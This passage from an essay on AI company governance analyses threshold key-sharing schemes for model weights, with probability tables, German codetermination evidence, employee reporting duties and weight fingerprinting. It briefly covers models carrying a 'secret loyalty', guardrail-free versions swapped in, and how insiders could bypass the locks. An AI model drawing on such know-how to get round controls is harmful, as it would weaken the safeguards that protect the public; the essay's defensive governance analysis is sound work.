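The value of a seat also depends on the powers that come with it. Suppose three employees and four outsiders each hold one key. The chief executive asks to copy the weights to a new data centre, saying the company needs it to serve more customers. One of the employees, a safety researcher, learns that the team serving customers has no plans for the site. Only people from the chief executive's office will have access to it.

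If employees hold full keys, their approvals and refusals count the same as everyone else's. Under a 4-of-7 rule with three employees and four outsiders, it takes four approvals to permit the copy and four refusals to block it, so the employees can do neither alone. If the leadership controls all three employees, it needs only one outsider to permit or block the copy. The four outsiders can also approve the copy without any employee.

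If five of the seven keyholders must approve, the three employees can stop the weights from being copied, but they need two outsiders to approve a copy. Leaders who control all three employees would also need two outsiders to copy the weights, but they could stop the outsiders from letting auditors check the weights for a secret loyalty. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the four outsiders could open the weights for an audit without the employees.

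Employees on German company boards have about as much power as the three employees under 4-of-7. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives (Jäger and Schoefer 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). In larger companies they elect half, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote.

A 1994 change in the law ended the one-third requirement for new stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague compared companies founded just before and just after the change and found no detectable effect on wages. Companies with worker directors invested no less than the others.

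So worker directors do not seem to have obstructed their companies to win concessions, but there is less evidence that they restrain executives. None of this research measured whether they stopped executives from abusing their power. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) attributes the small effects of such laws across Europe partly to how little authority they give workers. *Worker Directors* (Addison and Schnabel, 2009) suggests that employees may help to monitor management, but should probably have fewer than half the seats.

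The findings may not carry over to American companies either. Dammann and Eidenmüller (2021), in *Codetermination*, argue that employee-elected directors are a poor fit there. Jäger and Schoefer advise caution about applying their results to the United States, though they note similar findings from France, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile than in Germany. In any case, worker directors usually can't block a decision that all the shareholders' directors support, but under a 5-of-7 rule three employees could block one that all four outsiders support.

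### A power to block and nothing else

Management gains less from controlling employee keyholders if their keys can't replace an outsider's. A company could ensure this by splitting the secret that unlocks the weights into two numbers, both of which are needed to recover it. If the secret is 7, for example, the numbers could be 4 and 3, which add up to 7. (In practice, the company would choose one of the two at random.) It would share the first number among four outsiders, so that any three of them can rebuild it, and the second among three employees, so that any two of them can.

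In the example, the safety researcher could then block the copy if one other employee joined her. If the leadership controlled all three employees, it would still have to persuade three outsiders.

The table compares this with the other rules. The error rates are the same as before (10% for approving an improper request, 5% for blocking a legitimate one), except that employees controlled by the leadership always approve what the leadership wants.

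| Approvals needed | Improper request passes, everyone independent | Improper request passes, leaders control the employees | Legitimate request blocked, everyone independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 34% | 0.02% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 4 outsiders, with no employee keys | 0.37% | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 outsiders and 2 of 3 employees | 0.01% | 0.37% | 2.1% |

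If the leadership controls the employees, both seven-key rules are worse than having no employee keys. Under 4-of-7, the leaders start with three approvals, and the chance that at least one of the four outsiders makes a mistake is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With two locks, controlling the employees doesn't improve the leadership's chances.

However, two locks block more legitimate requests, about one in 50. Two captured employees could still stop the outsiders' audit unless the outsiders had another way to open the weights for auditors. The cryptography is simple, but using it to give AI company employees a veto is an inference, not a published proposal.

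### A duty to tell the outsiders

Under either seven-key rule, the safety researcher could refuse to approve the copy and the four outsiders might still approve it, because nobody has told them what the researcher found out. The company could instead give employees no vote but require each of them to report directly to the outsiders before the outsiders decide. The report could answer set questions, such as whether the site is in the company's plans and who will have access.

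Relying on one employee to tell the outsiders the truth requires much less courage from the group than relying on employees to block the copy. Suppose each of the three employees has an independent 60% chance of giving way to the chief executive. Under 5-of-7, all three must refuse to block the copy on their own, and the chance of that is only 6%. With two locks, two refusals are enough, and the chance of at least two is 35%. The chance that at least one employee tells the outsiders the truth is 78%, though it would be lower if the same pressure affected all three at once. The outsiders would also have to believe that employee if the other two contradicted her.

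Research on worker representation offers some indirect support. In Finland, companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, and they tend to choose information-sharing and a limited say in decisions. Jäger and Schoefer report that such arrangements appear to raise productivity and make employment more stable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share information about models' capabilities and uses with a significant number of employees and with trusted outsiders, but they do not propose requiring particular employees to report to keyholders.

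The company's secrets are the main obstacle. In Germany, companies with more than 100 permanent employees must keep a staff committee informed about their finances, production plans and site transfers. But they can withhold documents that might reveal trade secrets, and an AI company could claim that almost any document about its weights would do so. The outsiders would need to agree in advance to keep such secrets, and the company would have to give up the right to object.

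The report must also bypass the company's lawyers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's internal whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

Employees could check some facts for the outsiders. Davidson and colleagues suggest computing a digital fingerprint of a model just after training and saving it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. An employee at the new site could compute it again when the copy arrived. If the codes matched, nobody had swapped in a version without guardrails on the way. The match would not show what the chief executive's staff did with the model afterwards.

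### Safety staff, security staff and elected employees

Few employees would be good at everything the role requires. The ratings below are inferences from the kinds of work people do, and individuals will differ.

| Keyholder | Knowledge | Independence | Technical ability to bypass the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Strong on what the model could do and whether a test makes sense | Mixed, since many have firm convictions but leaders can close their team | Moderate, since some can retrain models |
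| Security staff | Strong on who sent the request and where the copy would go | Often weak, since their job is to carry out authorised requests | High, since some run the locks |
| Elected employees | Varies widely | Strong against a manager but weak against a popular chief executive | Usually low |

Security staff are the hardest group to assign a role. An engineer who maintains the system that combines the shares might be able to record the key when the keyholders use it. Giving him a share would add little protection against him, and a leader who controlled him might not need the other keyholders. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing a model's development among several teams so that no single team can easily insert a secret loyalty. By the same reasoning, a company should not give shares to the people who run this system, even though they may know most about where a copy of the weights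 is going. They could still have a duty to inform the outsiders.

Giving the three employee seats to a security engineer, a safety researcher and an elected employee would spread the knowledge more widely. For the new site, a security engineer who doesn't run the locks could find out who would have access, while the safety researcher could ask whether anyone had planned to use that access. The mix would also make a veto harder to abuse. With two locks, a safety researcher who wanted to block the company until it met her demands over her team's computing power would need help from the engineer or the elected employee, who may have no interest in her dispute.
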